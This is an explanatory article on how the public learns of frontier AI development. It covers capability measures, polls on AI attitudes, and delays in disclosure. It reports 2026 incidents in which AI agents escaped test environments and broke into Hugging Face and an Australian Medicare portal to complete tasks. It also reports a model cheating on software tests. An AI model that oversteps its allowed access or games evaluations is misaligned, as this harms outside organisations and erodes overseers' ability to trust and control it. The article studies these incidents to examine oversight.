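# Public awareness and democratic oversight of frontier AI development

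## How frontier AI is developed and how the public hears of it

Public awareness of frontier AI development is what people outside the industry have heard and know about the development of the most capable AI systems, and how important they think it is. Democratic oversight is the power of citizens or their representatives to learn what the developers do, question it and change it. Oversight cannot begin without some awareness, because a legislator cannot ask about a programme that nobody outside the company has heard of. Awareness and oversight both depend on information that a few companies hold.

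Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Most are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can write prose and computer code. Many now also work as agents, carrying out a series of steps on a computer towards a goal that a person has set. The companies that train these systems, called frontier developers, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are close behind.

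### How fast the systems improve

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and his colleagues did the work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems.

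METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that shows the chance of success falling as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how hard a task the model can manage, not that the model works alone for two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

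Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series in round figures. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Later estimates from the same tasks are unreliable. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warns that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270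 hours, depending on how the testers counted runs in which the model cheated.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a new version of the measure, which has much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. His figure comes from another outlet, The Information, so it deserves more caution than METR's own tables.

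The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon estimate. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After enlarging its task set in January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. That March, it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. Faisal's November figure is 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Someone whose opinion of AI comes from trying a chatbot last winter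 may be judging a much weaker system than today's.

However, a long horizon on METR's tasks does not carry over to every kind of work. Most of these tasks have an answer that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's curve misleads people about real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, the 80% figure for Mythos Preview was 4 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports part of his case, reporting that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without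 help in October 2026. Those tasks are far shorter than a working week, but the success rate is twice the 23% that OpenAI estimated for March. The sceptics have a good argument that models are less capable at real work than METR's chart suggests, but a weaker one against the claim that this capability is rising quickly.

### From training to launch

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. In the second, post-training, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems. People outside the company and its close partners usually cannot follow training while it is under way. OpenAI made an exception in late November 2026, when it published a graph of how well its successive models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares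 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary in an AI newsletter, thezvi points out that the graph included an internal model ahead of anything OpenAI had released. Readers could learn little about that model beyond its existence and roughly how it compared on one measure.

The company's own staff are the first to use a new model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, which they define as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies, and some may never be released. Outsiders know only what the developer chooses to report about this use. OpenAI, for example, reported that by October 2026 its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

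Before a launch, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and it may invite outsiders to do the same, including nonprofits such as METR or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These testers are usually the first people outside the company and its partners to examine the model closely, and they work on the company's terms. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before both sides agreed on the final text. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers generally give outsiders access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the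 public rarely sees.

Developers then release some models to a limited group of customers. The public may know from an announcement or the press that such a model exists, but can't try it. A public launch opens the model to anyone with an account, or to anyone who pays. Around the same time, the developer normally publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, has sections on cyberattacks, biological threats and the model's awareness of being tested, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card also mentions that OpenAI had been using the model internally. Outsiders who rely on system cards therefore learn of internal deployment when it is already under way.

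The stages overlap. Staff can use a model while testers are still evaluating it, and the developer may start training the next one before the public launch.

### From GPT-2 to the restricted launches of 2026

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full version out of concern about malicious use and released a much smaller one instead. MIT Technology Review reported that this first version was 8% of the full size and that OpenAI followed it with one about a quarter of the size, while selected research institutions studied the complete model. In August OpenAI released a version about half the size and still planned to wait a few months before releasing the largest, which came out in November. For those nine months, most people who wanted to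 know what the full GPT-2 could do had to rely on what OpenAI and its partners told them.

ChatGPT reversed this when OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone with an account could type a question and read the reply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Altman said in October 2025 that it had 800 million weekly users. No announcement or newspaper article about a language model had reached so many people. The public now encountered frontier AI mainly by using the product, and could check at least some of the companies' claims for themselves.

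In 2026 developers again began to restrict early access to their strongest models, so for a time the public heard about systems it could not try, as it had with GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its successor, Mythos 5, was available only briefly before the US government blocked it, as The Decoder noted that summer. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and said in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT users would get access over the coming days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first, as Business Today reported. The restrictions on Astra were brief, however, and far more people were paying attention than in 2019.

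### The routes by which word gets out

The most direct way for the public to learn about frontier AI is to use it, though users see only the released version with its safeguards on. METR's testers had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than customers do. They received a second version, labelled "railfree", and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it generates before its answer.

People depend first on the companies' announcements, in blog posts, system cards and executives' social media accounts, for what they cannot see as users. The press reports and questions these announcements, and sometimes uncovers things the companies had not announced. Outside testers and government institutes add their own findings, as far as their agreements allow. Brundage and colleagues observe that most independent assessors have less access and rely on public information and publicly available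 products. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) concludes that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies.

Two further routes depend less on the companies' goodwill. Present or former employees can go to an authority or a journalist, and legislators and other officials can hold hearings and question executives in public. People tend to use both routes after something has gone wrong or when someone fears it will.

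### A chain with six links

News of a development usually spreads in steps. The company notices the development and tells someone outside, the press reports it, people take it in, and institutions respond. Each step can be delayed.

The acceleration of research at Anthropic shows how the public hears of a development when nobody is hiding the main fact. Since October 2025, the company's models had been improving on its benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company expected progress to keep accelerating and had approached METR earlier in 2026. Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration, with access to internal data and staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration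 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, about thirteen months after the acceleration began. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because it takes months of data to detect a change of pace.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The report came out two days after the US midterm elections, when there was little room in the news for anything else, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers could not check the central finding, and one sceptic complained that too much was missing. Mother Jones also describes rules on independent auditing that are still slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and disputes in Congress.

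The links do not always come in this order. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

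## Public awareness: what people have heard, what they know and what they rank as important

Polls on public awareness of AI often conflate whether people have heard of AI, whether they use it, what they know about its development, and how high they rank it as a political issue. A student who uses ChatGPT for coursework every day could truthfully tell a pollster that she has heard "a lot" about AI, yet she may not know that companies use new models internally before releasing them, and she may vote mainly on rents. Her grandfather could truthfully give the same answer even if he has never opened a chatbot, because he follows the news closely enough to know about the July attack on Hugging Face and wants candidates to talk about it.

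### What people have heard

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, has asked Americans since 2022 how much they have heard or read about AI. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, 26% answered "a lot". The share rose to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in June 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% had heard "a lot", another 48% "a little" and 3% nothing, down from 15% in 2022. Its survey covered 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points.

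Until 2026, Pew's question began with a short explanation that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew removed the explanation that year, which may have changed how some people answered, so the one-point rise since 2025 is weak evidence of a real change. The rise from 26% to 47% is more reliable because Pew used the same wording throughout.

People who have heard a lot about AI may not have heard about frontier development. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked the same people what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 8% named robots or science fiction. According to the full results from Gottfried and colleagues, 1% named technology companies and less than half a percent named AI agents. The survey took place five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging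 Face, so agents may be better known now.

### What people use

About half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% use ChatGPT but only 6% use Claude, so most people have no direct experience of some of the leading systems. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

AI use is spreading quickly. The share of Americans who said they never used AI for personal activities in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by the research organisation NORC. Some people may use AI without realising it. In Pew's February survey, 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

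Many people who don't use chatbots choose not to. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use them was a major reason.

### What people know

Pollsters usually ask people to rate their own knowledge. In March 2026, 45% of American adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025. Many people had started using AI between the two polls, but Americans as a whole did not feel better informed.

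People may also misjudge what they know. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites a 2020 Australian survey in which most participants understood AI well enough, even if they thought they knew little about it.

Evidence of what people actually know is much thinner. The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, included a short quiz in a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. It had three questions, each with four possible answers and an "I don't know":

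- Which of these is an AI application: a fuel-injected engine, a USB stick, face recognition to unlock a phone, or an electric pencil sharpener?
- Which company is known for developing AI: Anthropic, Maersk, Rio Tinto or Allianz?
- Which is a feared consequence of AI: the sudden depletion of helium reserves, the mass production of convincing fake videos, worse handwriting, or a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles?

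About 3,274 people, or 23%, got all three questions right. That is low for such easy questions, but it probably exaggerates public ignorance. Nearly four in ten respondents failed a separate, rather demanding check that they were reading carefully, so some of the wrong answers may reflect haste. The 23% also covers all three questions together, so it does not show how many people recognised Anthropic.

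Someone could get a perfect score and still know little about frontier AI development, because the quiz has no questions about how companies train models, what they do with them before release or what has gone wrong. Researchers would measure awareness better by asking people whether they had heard of particular incidents, including some invented ones to detect guessing, and repeating the questions every few months.

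### Concern, pace and trust

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the incidents of 2026. The share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025). Only 10% were more excited than concerned in 2025.

Three national polls in the autumn of 2026 found the same general attitude to AI. CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most were worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and a larger share were worried that people would use the models to harm others. But very few wanted to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants development to slow down but also thinks the US must develop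 AI faster than China. These views are hard to reconcile, and a poll does not require respondents to do so.

In late September, the Associated Press and NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slow or at about the right speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half rated technological innovation that important, and slightly fewer said the same of competition with China.

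In a mid-October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. They were evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally. 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 33% that it would cause human extinction.

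In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Some of the distrust of government has more to do with party than with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share lacking confidence in government regulation fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats.

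### How the question shapes the answer

The polls show the same direction of opinion, but the percentages depend on the answers offered. When Pew asked about the pace of AI in February, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% chose "not sure". The Associated Press poll's published results show almost nobody undecided. Nearly the same share as in Pew's poll said "too fast", but more people chose each of the other two answers. Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the polls, but some of the difference probably comes from people who had no firm view and picked one of the answers offered.

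Offering only two answers can make opinion look more one-sided than it is. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred careful development of AI to manage potential risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose careful development. The question had no option for voters who were content with the current pace, and few people like to oppose being careful.

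Questions about feelings have the same problem. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so a cautious person has to call that caution concern or say that concern and excitement are about equal. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens pick as many feelings as they liked in spring 2026, the most common was "cautious", at 54%, ahead of "concerned" at 47% and "skeptical" at 38%.

Some people have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Political scientists call answers made up on the spot non-attitudes, a term from Philip Converse's work in the 1960s. In a 1980 experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. In a small example from Pew's survey, half of the 127 people who had heard or read nothing at all about AI still predicted how it would affect society over the next 20 years,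 while the other half were unsure.

People can also answer questions about the political parties without having thought about AI policy, by naming the party they usually vote for. In April 2026, 51% of registered voters told Fox News (2026) that the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose the Republicans, so almost everyone picked a party. Yet few people in the Associated Press poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, and an NBC News poll reported in The Washington Times (2026) found that voters trusted neither.

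For the same reason, the finding that 33% see a high risk of human extinction from AI does not show that a third of the public regularly worries about it. Respondents were rating a danger that the pollster had raised. The finding that most Americans think AI is moving too fast is much more reliable, because a majority says so whether or not the poll offers a "not sure" option.

### The deficit model

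One explanation for this worry is that people are wary of the technology because they don't understand it, so better information should make them view it more favourably. Researchers call this the deficit model. If it is right, developers could treat public concern mainly as a problem of education.

The British sociologist Brian Wynne became the best-known critic of this idea through his research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, officials restricted the sale of sheep from the area. They expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but they lasted for years. Wynne found that the farmers had good reasons to distrust the scientists, who had been too sure of themselves and had ignored what the farmers knew about their own land and animals. He argued that people judge the institutions behind a technology as well as the technology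 itself, and that more facts about radiation would not have restored the farmers' trust.

Defenders of the deficit model reply that knowledge still makes some difference to attitudes. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science were slightly more favourable towards it.

For AI, the differences between age groups are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the model. In Pew's February survey, 61% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was no more likely to expect AI to be good for society (14% against 15%) and was more likely to expect harm (48% against 35%). The pattern was similar in ABC's October poll, where 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

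Polls conflict on how young people view AI's effect on jobs. CBS News (2026) found in May that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggested that familiarity might be the reason. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two months earlier, found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs.

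The model does better when Pew compares people by how much they have heard, whatever their age:

| Expected effect of AI on society | Heard a lot | Heard a little |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20% | 13% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 31% |
| Negative | 39% | 41% |
| Not sure | 8% | 16% |

People who have heard a lot about AI are more hopeful about it and less often unsure than people who have heard less, but they are almost as likely to expect harm. Their greater hope may come from something other than having heard more. Men and people with high incomes have heard more about AI and are also more optimistic, possibly because they expect to gain from it.

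Having heard a lot about AI is a poor measure of knowledge, but Lundgren and Tallberg also tested knowledge directly with a three-question quiz. People who answered all three questions correctly supported regulating AI slightly more than the rest, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for age, education, income and other traits. Both groups preferred safety to innovation by a similar margin. If ignorance drove the demand for regulation, people who did well on the quiz should have wanted less of it.

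The best evidence for the deficit model comes from comparing the public with people who work on AI. In a 2025 survey by Loakman and Lin, 83% of 212 members of the public thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of 76 AI academics and industry professionals. The sample is small, mostly European, and recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, so it doesn't represent any country's population. The experts also earn their living from AI, which could make them view it more favourably regardless of what they know. Three in ten of the public respondents worked in other areas of technology, and their views did not differ significantly from the other public respondents' views.

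In these surveys, familiarity with AI seems to make some people more hopeful without making many less afraid. This gives little support to the idea that people worry because they know too little. None of the surveys followed the same people as they learned more, but researchers can do this in citizens' assemblies by comparing members' views before and after they hear evidence.

### Opinion outside the United States

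Most of these polls are American, and opinion elsewhere differs in some ways. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in all seven countries whether AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages ran from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, with the US at 5.4. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity rather than a risk. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of fear, since people can welcome a technology and still want rules for it.

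The researchers then gave each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers combined these features at random so they could calculate how much each one affected people's choices. Aiming at safety made people more likely to choose a proposal by 22 percentage points in the UK, 21 in Germany, 17 in the US, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. The effects in India (3 points) and China (1 point) were too small to rule out chance.

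The method makes people choose between goals, which ordinary polls seldom do, but the samples came from online panels that included too few people with little schooling in several countries. To correct for this in India, the survey company weighted some respondents more than 17 times as heavily as the average, so a few people had a large influence on the Indian results.

### What people rank as important

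People can be very concerned about AI and still care more about other issues. Salience, the importance people give an issue relative to others, matters to politicians because they can safely ignore a worry that never decides a vote. Pollsters can measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, or to rank AI against issues such as prices, health care and immigration.

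Some polls appear to measure how important AI is to voters but do not. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of American voters think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combines two subjects, so a voter who cares only about jobs would agree. Voters also didn't have to choose between such a plan and other priorities, and most would probably want candidates to have a clear plan for almost any issue. The Associated Press poll compared priorities only within AI policy, so it can show that people put human control ahead of competition with China, but not that they put AI ahead of the cost of living. Exit polls and election results are better evidence of how much AI mattered to voters in November.

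Many Americans seemed to think AI deserved more attention than it was getting. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 36% said people made AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is, 21% said a bigger deal, and 36% said people described it about right. Nearly three-quarters said it was extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is.

Data centres were the part of AI development most visible in election campaigns before the midterms, and the Los Angeles Times described them as prominent in major races. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building more of them in the US, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. A voter can see a data centre being built nearby and object to its effect on the neighbourhood without knowing which company will use it or what models it will train there.

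## The lag: what comes late, by how much, and compared with what

In an August 2026 JWS Research poll, 44% of Australian respondents saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website two months earlier, but respondents could not take this into account because the public only heard about it in late September.

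The lag between a development and the response to it has five parts:

- discovery, the time until somebody notices what has happened;
- disclosure, the time until those who know tell the people affected or the public;
- coverage, the time until the press reports it;
- uptake, the time until a large share of the public has heard of it and had a chance to form a view;
- institutional response, the time until a government, legislature or regulator acts.

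These intervals have different causes. Better monitoring helps a company discover a breach sooner, but the public won't learn of it any sooner if the company then keeps quiet, and a company cannot disclose a breach it hasn't noticed.

### Ninety-eight days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model by having it answer research questions from published statistics. One question was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about Australia's national health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation at length. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

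OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the breach. It started looking only after the attack on Hugging Face in July, when it went back over earlier training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". (In Australia the breach happened early on 19 June, which is why some accounts give that date.)

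Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. It said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says the inbox also attracts hoaxes, which helps to explain why nobody called the minister immediately.

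The government then took two weeks to tell the public. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its system on 15 September and reported it to the national cybersecurity centre. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and his office learned of it that weekend, and he announced the breach in New York on 24 September. At a press conference, a journalist asked whether he had waited because the news would help his case for AI standards at the United Nations that week. He answered that the government had been establishing the facts (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The tabled emails show that his officials were also worried that OpenAI might disclose the breach before they were ready.

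The media covered the breach almost immediately, and the story dominated Australian headlines. It is harder to say when the public took in the news. Repeating the JWS survey would give some idea of whether opinion had changed, but it would not show how many people had heard about the breach.

Parts of the institutional response were just as quick. Albanese announced a taskforce the same day and referred the incident to an existing parliamentary committee. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The government does not plan to introduce new legislation until 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, as saying that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models. The Office of AI, which will oversee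 the design of national standards, had existed only since July.

Albanese complained mostly about the time OpenAI took to tell his government. OpenAI conceded the point in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing, "We also should have handled our response better." Emailing the government on 12 August would have saved only a month. More than half of the 98 days had passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff, which would have saved far more time.

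### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack much sooner, mainly because the victim noticed it. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July and that the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI staff found traces in their logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July. Much of this timeline comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

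On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. The international press had the story by the next day, when the German broadcaster DW published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The details took longer. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post and promised more in the coming weeks. OpenAI published its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, and attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

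Two other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed a breach from May.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Public heard | Time from start to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 24 September | 98 days |
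| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 18–20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 5 days, 10 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April | by 30 July | 30 July | 3–4 months |
| Google | May | by September | September | 3–5 months |

The table probably understates the lag, because it can include only incidents that somebody found and made public. One discovery can also lead to others. For example, the Hugging Face attack prompted the review that found the Medicare breach. OpenAI is now checking tests back to November 2025, and anything it finds from that month will be almost a year old. Albanese did not know about dozens of other cases when he announced the Medicare breach, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

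In the break-ins by human hackers that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, the intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. Hugging Face noticed its intruder sooner, while Services Australia learned of its intruder from an email after 84 days. European data protection law normally requires organisations to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours. That law did not apply to the Medicare case, but 29 days to disclosure is slow by comparison.

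It may be reasonable to tell the public later than the victim, because an early announcement can help attackers if the flaw hasn't been fixed. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, tells a software company about a flaw straight away, but normally gives it 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing the details. The risk of helping attackers is a fair defence of the Australian government's two-week delay. It doesn't justify OpenAI's month-long delay well, because Services Australia couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about.

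### Models the public has not heard of

The public also sees new capabilities late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, so millions of people formed their first impression of a modern language model when OpenAI already had a much better one. On METR's time-horizon measure, GPT-4 could manage tasks about eight times as long as GPT-3.5 could. Some people used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it, because Microsoft had put it into its Bing search engine in February and confirmed this only on the day OpenAI released the model.

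OpenAI spent much of those seven months testing GPT-4 and making it safer, so releasing it sooner would not necessarily have been better for the public. But a developer can tell people about a model without releasing it.

When a model stays inside the company, there is no launch date by which the public is sure to find out about it. A 2026 example is the model in the Medicare case, which OpenAI was using by 18 June and never intended to release. The Australian public heard about it 98 days later, and only because of what it had done. OpenAI had mentioned an unreleased model in July in connection with Hugging Face, though it is unclear whether this was the same one. If the agent had found its skin-medicine statistics in the ordinary way, there might have been no announcement.

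### Converting delay into progress

A delay matters more when the technology is changing quickly. If a measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows during a delay by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time). With a doubling time of four months, which is close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon, the newest systems after a six-month delay could complete tasks about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as long as the newest systems could when the delay began.

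| Delay | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's disclosure, 10 days | 1.06 times | 1.03 times |
| Medicare breach to announcement, 98 days | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| A 14-month parliamentary inquiry | 11 times | 4 times |

The last row shows how long one UK parliamentary committee took to produce a report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its inquiry in July 2025, took evidence at ten sessions and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee acknowledges many high-profile developments since it stopped taking evidence, and concedes that "No report can keep pace" with the change.

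Much of their report is about sexualised deepfakes, discrimination against prisoners and workers, and who should be liable when an AI system does harm. None of this depends on whether the best model can complete a one-hour task or an eleven-hour one, so the report was not eleven times out of date. An assessment of what agents can do on a computer network would age much faster.

The calculation also assumes that the trend holds throughout the delay, and it covers only the kind of task that METR tests, mostly in software. A horizon 2.8 times as long does not make a system 2.8 times as useful or dangerous. The public keeps learning while it waits for news of one incident, because people can try the models that developers release. Still, the figures show that evidence about a particular model's abilities goes out of date quickly, and that the same few months of official procedure matter more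 when progress is fast.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers worried about this lag long before ChatGPT. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called it the pacing problem in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that the gap was growing because technologies such as genetics and computing were developing faster and faster, while legislatures, regulators and courts were if anything slowing down. Even a good law can fall behind, because legislators write it for existing technology and seldom return to it. Marchant suggested remedies such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them, scheduled reviews, and professional codes and standards that can change faster than statutes.

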